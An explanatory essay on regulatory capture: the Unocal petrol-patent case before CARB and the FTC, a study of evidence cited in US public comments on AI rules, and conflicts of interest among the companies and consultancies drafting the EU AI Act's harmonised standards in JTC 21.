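In 1988 California's legislature ordered CARB to cut car pollution sharply and cost-effectively by the end of 2000. Unocal's scientists began testing fuels in January 1990, at first in a single car. In May they showed executives how eight properties of petrol affected three kinds of exhaust pollution, and the executives approved more tests and a patent application. One of the properties was T50, the temperature at which half of a fuel has evaporated. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2003), describes what happened next.

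| Date | Unocal | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | Applies for a patent | |
| 11 June 1991 | | Holds a workshop on draft limits, with none for T50 |
| 20 June 1991 | Presents its research to staff and argues for T50 | |
| 1 July 1991 | Sends its equations in confidence, says they may give it a "competitive advantage", and offers to consider publishing them if CARB pursues a predictive model | Agrees to develop the model |
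| 27 August 1991 | Writes that the data is "non-proprietary" and available to anyone | Uses the equations to set a T50 limit |
| 22 November 1991 | | Adopts limits on eight properties, including T50 |
| March 1992 | Amends its patent claims to match the limits more closely | |
| February 1994 | Receives the patent | |
| June 1994 | | Adds the predictive model as another way to comply |
| January 1995 | Announces the patent | Learns of it |

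Unocal fought the case, and no judge ever ruled on whether this account was accurate.

The predictive model was a formula that estimated emissions from a fuel's composition. A refiner could exceed one of the limits if the model predicted that the fuel would be no dirtier overall. This made the rule more like a performance standard, but the model also used T50, and the FTC alleged that refiners had no practical way to avoid the patent. Unocal's pending claims covered five of the eight properties that CARB limited.

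In its August letter, Unocal referred only to data. A company can give away its measurements and still patent a fuel based on them, so the letter may have been literally true. But eight weeks earlier Unocal had said the same equations might give it a competitive advantage, and CARB could reasonably have read the second letter as giving up that advantage. Unocal also kept raising the issue of costs without mentioning the royalties it hoped to charge. Before the rule became final in November 1992, it opposed a two-year exemption for small refiners, arguing that this would make the rule less cost-effective.

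CARB would probably have taken those royalties into account. An oil industry association had given it a study of the rule's cost per gallon that included royalties on other companies' patents. Unocal sat on the association's committees and did not mention its own. In the table saw case, the CPSC left royalties out of its estimate, but everyone knew that SawStop had patents. If CARB had known about Unocal's, it could have dropped the T50 limit, bargained for a cheap licence, or decided that cleaner air was worth the price. The FTC alleged that disclosure would have changed the rule, the royalty terms, or both.

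### What the royalty cost

When Unocal announced its patent, the rule was about to take effect and refiners had already spent billions of dollars on their plants. In March 1995 Unocal assured Governor Pete Wilson that it would not stop anyone from making compliant petrol. Five days after meeting CARB's staff that month, it filed another patent application based on the original one. It eventually held five patents from the same research.

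Six refiners, including Chevron, Exxon and Shell, sued to invalidate the first patent and lost. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *FTC judge rules for Unocal in latest California RFG patent battle*, a federal jury set the royalty at 5.75 cents a gallon in 1997. The verdict covered sales from March to July 1996, and the refiners paid Unocal $91m in damages, costs and legal fees.

On one billion gallons, the royalty is

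*1,000,000,000 × $0.0575 = $57.5m.*

Unocal's own economist testified that drivers would pay 90% of any royalty through higher prices, which is about $51.8m of that sum. Companies that took a licence without going to court paid between 1.2 and 3.4 cents a gallon, or $12m to $34m on the same volume of petrol.

The FTC estimated that the patents could cost more than $500m a year. Californians used about 14.8 billion gallons of petrol annually, and the rule's summer requirements applied for up to eight months, or about 9.9 billion gallons. At the jury's rate, royalties on that much petrol would be $567m. This is close to a ceiling, because it assumes that every gallon of summer petrol would incur the royalty. Unocal told investors to expect up to $150m a year from licences. After selling its west coast refineries in 1997, it could earn money from the rule without having to comply with it.

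### Why misleading an agency may not count as lobbying

In November 2003 Michael Chappell, an administrative law judge at the FTC, dismissed the complaint. He held that Noerr-Pennington, the doctrine that protects lobbying from antitrust law, covered most of Unocal's conduct. In his view, CARB had acted much like a legislature and had not depended entirely on Unocal, since many others had also commented. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects Unocal Charges* called the ruling a setback for consumer advocates, California's attorney general and rival oil companies, all of whom had supported the FTC. The oil companies had a financial interest in the case because they were paying Unocal.

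The FTC's five commissioners unanimously reinstated the complaint in July 2004. Their chairman, Timothy Muris, gave the reasons in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*. Antitrust law tolerates lies in politics partly because legislators expect them. Legislators also hear from the other side, may decide for almost any reason, and answer to voters. Nobody can easily prove which argument changed their minds. On the facts alleged, Muris found that CARB was in a different position:

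- It relied on accurate technical data, so it had reason to expect the truth.
- The legislature had told it what to achieve and what to consider, and a court could strike down a rule that lacked substantial evidence.
- Only Unocal knew what its patent claims said, because the patent office then kept applications secret. Only Unocal knew whether it would enforce them.
- CARB had to keep a record and explain its decision, so a court could trace the effect of Unocal's statements. CARB's own explanation called Unocal's study the only one that evaluated T50 and included a statistical analysis.

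The false statement must also be deliberate, checkable and central to the decision. Lobbying is protected mainly because a government that knowingly adopts a rule that hurts competition has chosen that harm itself. That reason no longer applies under these conditions, because an agency that does not know about a patent has not chosen to make everyone pay for it.

The FTC's summary of the opinion adds the condition that a court must be able to undo the harm without undermining the agency the company deceived. That was fairly easy here, because stopping the royalties would leave the petrol rule in place. CARB itself supported the FTC, as did California and 21 other states.

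The opinion held only that the FTC could win if it proved its allegations. In 1993 the Supreme Court had expressly declined to decide whether a company could lose this protection through fraud. Most federal appeals courts accepted some exception for misrepresentation, but they disagreed about how it worked, and one doubted that it existed.

A trial ran from October 2004 to January 2005. Before the judge ruled, Chevron agreed to buy Unocal for about $18bn and the FTC settled with both companies. The FTC's *Union Oil Company of California; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2005) required Unocal to stop enforcing the patents, give up the rest of their term and drop its lawsuits. The FTC also wanted this because Unocal's licensees sent Unocal detailed production reports, which Chevron could have used to monitor its competitors. The royalties were small compared with the $18bn purchase, which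 probably made the settlement easier to reach.

The settlement gave the FTC everything it needed to protect drivers from future royalties, and the FTC acknowledged that losing the case would have cost drivers an immense amount. But Unocal admitted no violation, and the settlement did not require it to repay the $91m. Consumers who had already paid higher prices sued separately, and those cases ended in a $48m settlement, according to the law firm Tycko & Zavareei's *Outcome*. A company that tried the same thing today could still argue that the law protects it.

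### What rulemaking makes public

CARB is a state agency, but it followed much the same procedure as federal ones. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and has to consider them before it issues the final version. CARB published its proposal, took written comments and held long hearings. In October 1991 it also printed Unocal's equations, so competitors could check the science, but they could not see the patent office's confidential files.

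The patent office now publishes most applications 18 months after filing. Under that rule, Unocal's would have become public in June 1992, about seven months after CARB adopted the limits but before the rule was final. That might have been early enough for CARB to reconsider. But an applicant that seeks protection only in the United States can still ask the office to keep its application secret until the patent is granted.

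Records of meetings would have helped even less. No general federal law requires agencies to publish a record of every meeting with outsiders about a rule, although many do so under their own policies. A 1993 executive order requires the White House office that reviews major rules to disclose its meetings with outsiders. A similar log at CARB would have shown only that an oil company had come to talk about petrol, as anyone would expect.

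The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up a group of outsiders to advise it. The group must represent a balance of viewpoints. Its meetings are generally open to the public, with advance notice and published records. Experts who serve in their own right usually have to disclose their finances to the agency and stay out of matters that affect them. Members who represent an industry usually don't, because everyone expects them to speak for it. The Act does not cover a company that meets an agency on its own, as Unocal did.

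None of these rules generally requires commenters to say who paid for their research or whether they have applied for a patent on what they recommend. Although lying to a federal agency can be a crime, withholding information usually isn't. An AI company could therefore propose a model-testing method to a federal agency without mentioning that it hoped to charge everyone else for using it. By contrast, the Supreme Court requires outsiders who file briefs in its cases to name anyone else who helped pay for the brief. OMB also expects private standards bodies to have a policy on licensing patents if they want federal agencies to use their work.

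In its 2003 complaint, the FTC suggested requiring Unocal to employ an FTC-approved officer to tell standards bodies and regulators about its patents whenever it took part in their work. The settlement left out this requirement, which would have bound only Unocal anyway. Agencies could get most of the benefit by asking every commenter who submits research to disclose who funded it and any relevant patents or patent applications. Companies might object that this would alert competitors to an invention before the patent office had decided on it. An agency could address that objection by asking only whether an application exists and on what terms the company would license any resulting patent.

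### The evidence in comments on AI

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage well-resourced companies gain by submitting large amounts of technical information to regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in American AI policy. They found 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by 10 federal agencies. After they removed comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), copies from mass campaigns and a few other kinds of file, 2,664 remained.

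An AI model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. It was reasonably accurate on 101 documents that the researchers had marked up by hand. The researchers then compared different kinds of commenters, holding comment length constant.

| Commenter | Sources cited (business = 1) | Research articles cited (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference |
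| Government bodies | 2.2 | About 6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | About 3 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. They were not clearly more likely than others to cite their own work, but 38 organisations, or 5% of the commenters in that part of the study, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. That comparison is tentative because it included only 117 business citations.

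Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because they draw on many kinds of source. Their data don't justify that label, because the researchers did not look at how commenters used their sources, and a group can cite 50 studies that all support its own side.

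The finding about industry is more solid, but it only counts citations, and Unocal needed just one study. Its research mattered because CARB had nothing else on T50, yet a count like this might have recorded it as one company citing itself once. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether comments changed the rules, since many of the 40 proceedings have not led to one. Other research they discuss suggests that agencies often acknowledge comments without acting on them. In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. But former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which is what Unocal gave CARB.

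The study counted a citation as a self-citation if an author of the cited work belonged to the organisation that commented. University research that a company had paid for would therefore not count as the company's own. The researchers could not easily have found such research, because commenters rarely have to disclose that funding.

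## The companies and consultancies writing Europe's AI standards

The European Union leaves much of the technical detail of its AI Act to standards written by a private committee called JTC 21. California's air regulators, by contrast, relied on Unocal's research but wrote the petrol rule themselves. JTC 21's members include AI companies that must obey the Act and firms that sell help with obeying it, such as Deloitte, EY and IBM, which have a commercial interest in what the standards require. There is no public evidence that any of these firms added a requirement in order to sell its own services, but such evidence would be hard to find because the committee publishes neither its minutes nor the names of its members' employers.

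### How a standard gets legal force

Many of the Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. Companies that provide these systems must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. The wording leaves many questions open. For example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but legislators did not say how much risk is acceptable.

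The EU has written product laws this way since 1985. Legislators set essential requirements, and European standards bodies fill in the details. For AI, the work belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, according to Euronews (2025). They set up JTC 21 as a joint committee in 2021. In its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how a harmonised standard comes about:

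1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular parts of the Act.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft.
3. Anyone interested can comment on the draft through a national standards body.
4. The national standards bodies vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

If a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to justify their own methods, as with the code on marking AI-generated content.

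### Two counts of the members

*Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, is based on a partial list of JTC 21's members. The researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee, then adding others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as taking part.

| Employer or affiliation | People | Share |
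|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

The study missed many members, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. If the true number was 200, companies and consultancies could have made up from 39% to 68% of the committee, depending on who the 57 missing members were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have much more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, so the sample may contain too many consultants.

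In March 2025, a JTC 21 task group surveyed members about their backgrounds. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged that industry still had the majority. The membership may have changed, but the survey and the earlier study may also have used different categories. A self-employed consultant, for example, could count as an independent in the survey and as a consultancy in the study. The survey results are on a password-protected platform, and the Commission did not give the response rate, so outsiders can't tell which count is more accurate.

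CEN and CENELEC gave no figures of their own in their reply to the Ombudsman. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, and pointed to JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Large companies can afford to pay staff to be among those five. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said they can also offer their internal policies as a starting point for a draft. If the committee accepts the text, the company that supplied it has a head start.

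### What some of the members sell

At least five of the organisations in the study sell compliance products as well as helping to write the standards.

| Member | Representatives found | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Several | Advice on managing AI and complying with the Act |
| EY | Several | Advice on managing AI and complying with the Act |
| DEKRA | Two | Testing and certification of products and management systems |
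| IBM | Four | watsonx.governance, software for documenting AI models and tracking their risks |
| Microsoft | Four | Purview, software for protecting data and tracking compliance with laws, including the AI Act |

IBM and Microsoft also provide AI systems, so they would have to follow the rules they help write, and they sell software that helps other companies comply. A strict standard would raise both their own costs and their customers' demand for that software, so their reasons to oppose and support it partly cancel out. Deloitte, EY and DEKRA earn much more from helping other companies comply than they could lose by having to comply themselves.

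The consultancies' other clients also create conflicts of interest. Consultants on JTC 21 do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, whereas American standards bodies usually count a consultant as part of the industry that pays for the work. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. One anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries express very similar opinions and later realised that "they all have the same line manager". If that account is accurate, the people from those seven countries were expressing one company's view.

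National standards bodies also have a financial interest because they sell the standards. DIN (2026), the German body, charges from €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act. BSI, its British counterpart, still takes part in European standards work after Brexit and runs a business that certifies companies' management systems. On 23 July 2026, BSI said EN 18286 could help companies while "providing presumption of conformity" (BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026)). The Commission did not cite the standard until October, so companies that bought it in July did not yet have that presumption.

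### Whether members wrote rules to sell their services

EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet the law. Such a standard is bound to create work for consultants and software sellers. But legislators, not JTC 21, decided in Article 17 of the Act that providers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system. The committee could only influence how much work complying would take.

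The public can read drafts during the comment period, but the drafts do not show who proposed each clause. The minutes and members' written contributions might, but they are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in AI standards and described many attempts to keep the rules light. It did not report any case of a member adding a requirement to create business for itself.

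The closest case concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations should manage AI. Companies can already buy certificates showing they follow it, and Promptfoo's software maps test results to it. An expert who worked on both the international and the European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the Act's quality management standard. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

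If they had succeeded, existing certificates would have become much more valuable in Europe, and firms that sell them would have gained customers. The technology companies probably cared more about their own costs. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said global companies wanted European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, which would let them use the same procedures everywhere.

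JTC 21 decided to go through the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also found the standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act is meant to prevent risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, but the safeguards worked. Companies that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 still have some advantage, since BSI tells them in *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) that they can map the Act's obligations to the system they already have.

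Most of the pressure Hallensleben described was for recommendations of good practice instead of enforceable requirements. Such vague wording would save regulated companies money. Consultancies might also benefit, because their clients would need help interpreting it. The two groups could therefore support the same weak text for different reasons, although nobody has shown that they did.

### Funded seats and national votes

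Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standard-setting, gives four kinds of interest a right to take part. The European Commission reports the average yearly funding for the groups that represent them. This funding has to cover all the groups' standards work, not just AI.

| Group | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65m | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
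| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37m | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These groups can influence a draft while experts are writing it. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and small companies have good reason to resist requirements that would force them to hire consultants. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that protect consumers.

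But only the national standards bodies, not the four groups, can vote on the finished standard. Each body agrees its position in its own committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has a branch, while a small company usually joins only one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though delegation leaders must present their national committee's agreed position.

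National voting therefore protects small countries from large ones, but it gives the public less protection from large companies. The vote also comes after the specialists have written the standard, and a national committee with few active members may have little choice but to accept it.

### The Commission's assessment

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, so CEN and CENELEC cannot give their own work legal force. The Commission had hired EY to assess drafts of earlier standards. EY also had people on JTC 21 and worked for several companies with an interest in the AI standards, so if it had assessed those too, it would have been helping to judge the work of a committee it sat on. After Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

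Commission staff review the draft standards instead, with help from the Joint Research Centre, the EU's scientific service. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The Commission's checklist calls for clear wording, reproducible tests, and requirements that concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Reviewers could use that last criterion to object to a clause requiring companies to employ staff with a particular certificate, which would benefit anyone selling the training.

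The checklist is less useful against a requirement that is clear and lawful but more expensive than necessary. In its reply, the Commission said it could not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard met the legal requirements, and it did not mention testing whether a cheaper method would protect people equally well. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard even after citation, but only on the ground that it does not fully satisfy the law.

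If a standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications. The Act allows this when, for example, the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights or do not comply with the Commission's request (Springlex, 2024). Companies that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission would still need technical advice to write them, probably from some of the same companies that help write the standards. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to use the power but would reconsider if a finished standard proved unsatisfactory.

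### What the public can see

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. People can now ask the Commission for a cited standard instead of buying it, although national standards bodies still sell copies.

The ruling helps people who need to obey or criticise a finished standard, but not people who want to know how it was developed. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect, so the public has no special right to see it or the documents behind it, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's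 *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)).

Even the Commission can't easily find out who employs the experts. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings and can use the committee's online platform, but it lists only the national body that appointed each person. An official could see that Ireland had sent someone, but not that the person worked for Microsoft.

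Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban experts with conflicts of interest, but disclosure would not exclude anyone. JTC 21 could publish each member's employer and ask consultants to name the clients they represent. On publishing the membership, the Commission said only that it would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

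Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the standards properly before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions.

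### Late standards and the market for advice

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the delays on the complexity of the subject, limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee.

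In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of existing experts finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They also cut the number of steps before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A smaller group can work faster, but each member has more influence, so it matters more who employs them.

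The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, then amended the Act to give companies more time, partly because the standards were late.

| | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

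EN 18286 is the only standard the Commission has cited so far. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That left companies with high-risk uses almost 14 months to prepare. The other standards were still in development that month, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini. Their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

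A late standard can increase demand for advice because companies have to interpret the law without it. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Legislators acknowledged in the July amendment that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some of that extra cost presumably went to consultants and lawyers.

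JTC 21's members knew what the draft standards contained, and that knowledge was particularly valuable to sell. Until the committee began releasing drafts for comment, anyone without inside access had to piece together their contents from minutes and work programmes, according to the AI Standards Hub. A consultancy with a seat could plan its services around a standard before its competitors had seen it, even if it hadn't changed the text. Publishing drafts and minutes earlier would reduce this advantage.

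Postponing the rules has the opposite effect, because companies can put off buying advice. Suppose 100 companies would each pay €30,000 for help with a standard that arrived on time, or €3m in total. If the standard is late and legislators postpone the rules, 40 cautious companies might each pay €50,000 for advice on the law alone and another €20,000 to adjust once the standard arrives, while the other 60 wait and pay €30,000 each. Advisers would then earn €4.6m. If all 100 companies waited, advisers would earn the same €3m, only later. As this invented example shows, advisers gain from a delay only if enough companies are unwilling to wait.

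Certification firms could gain more directly. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that provides certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must pay an approved independent certification body. Most other high-risk uses need only a self-assessment, so this market is fairly small. But a certification firm on JTC 21 would be helping to write standards that let some of its potential customers assess their own systems instead of hiring it.
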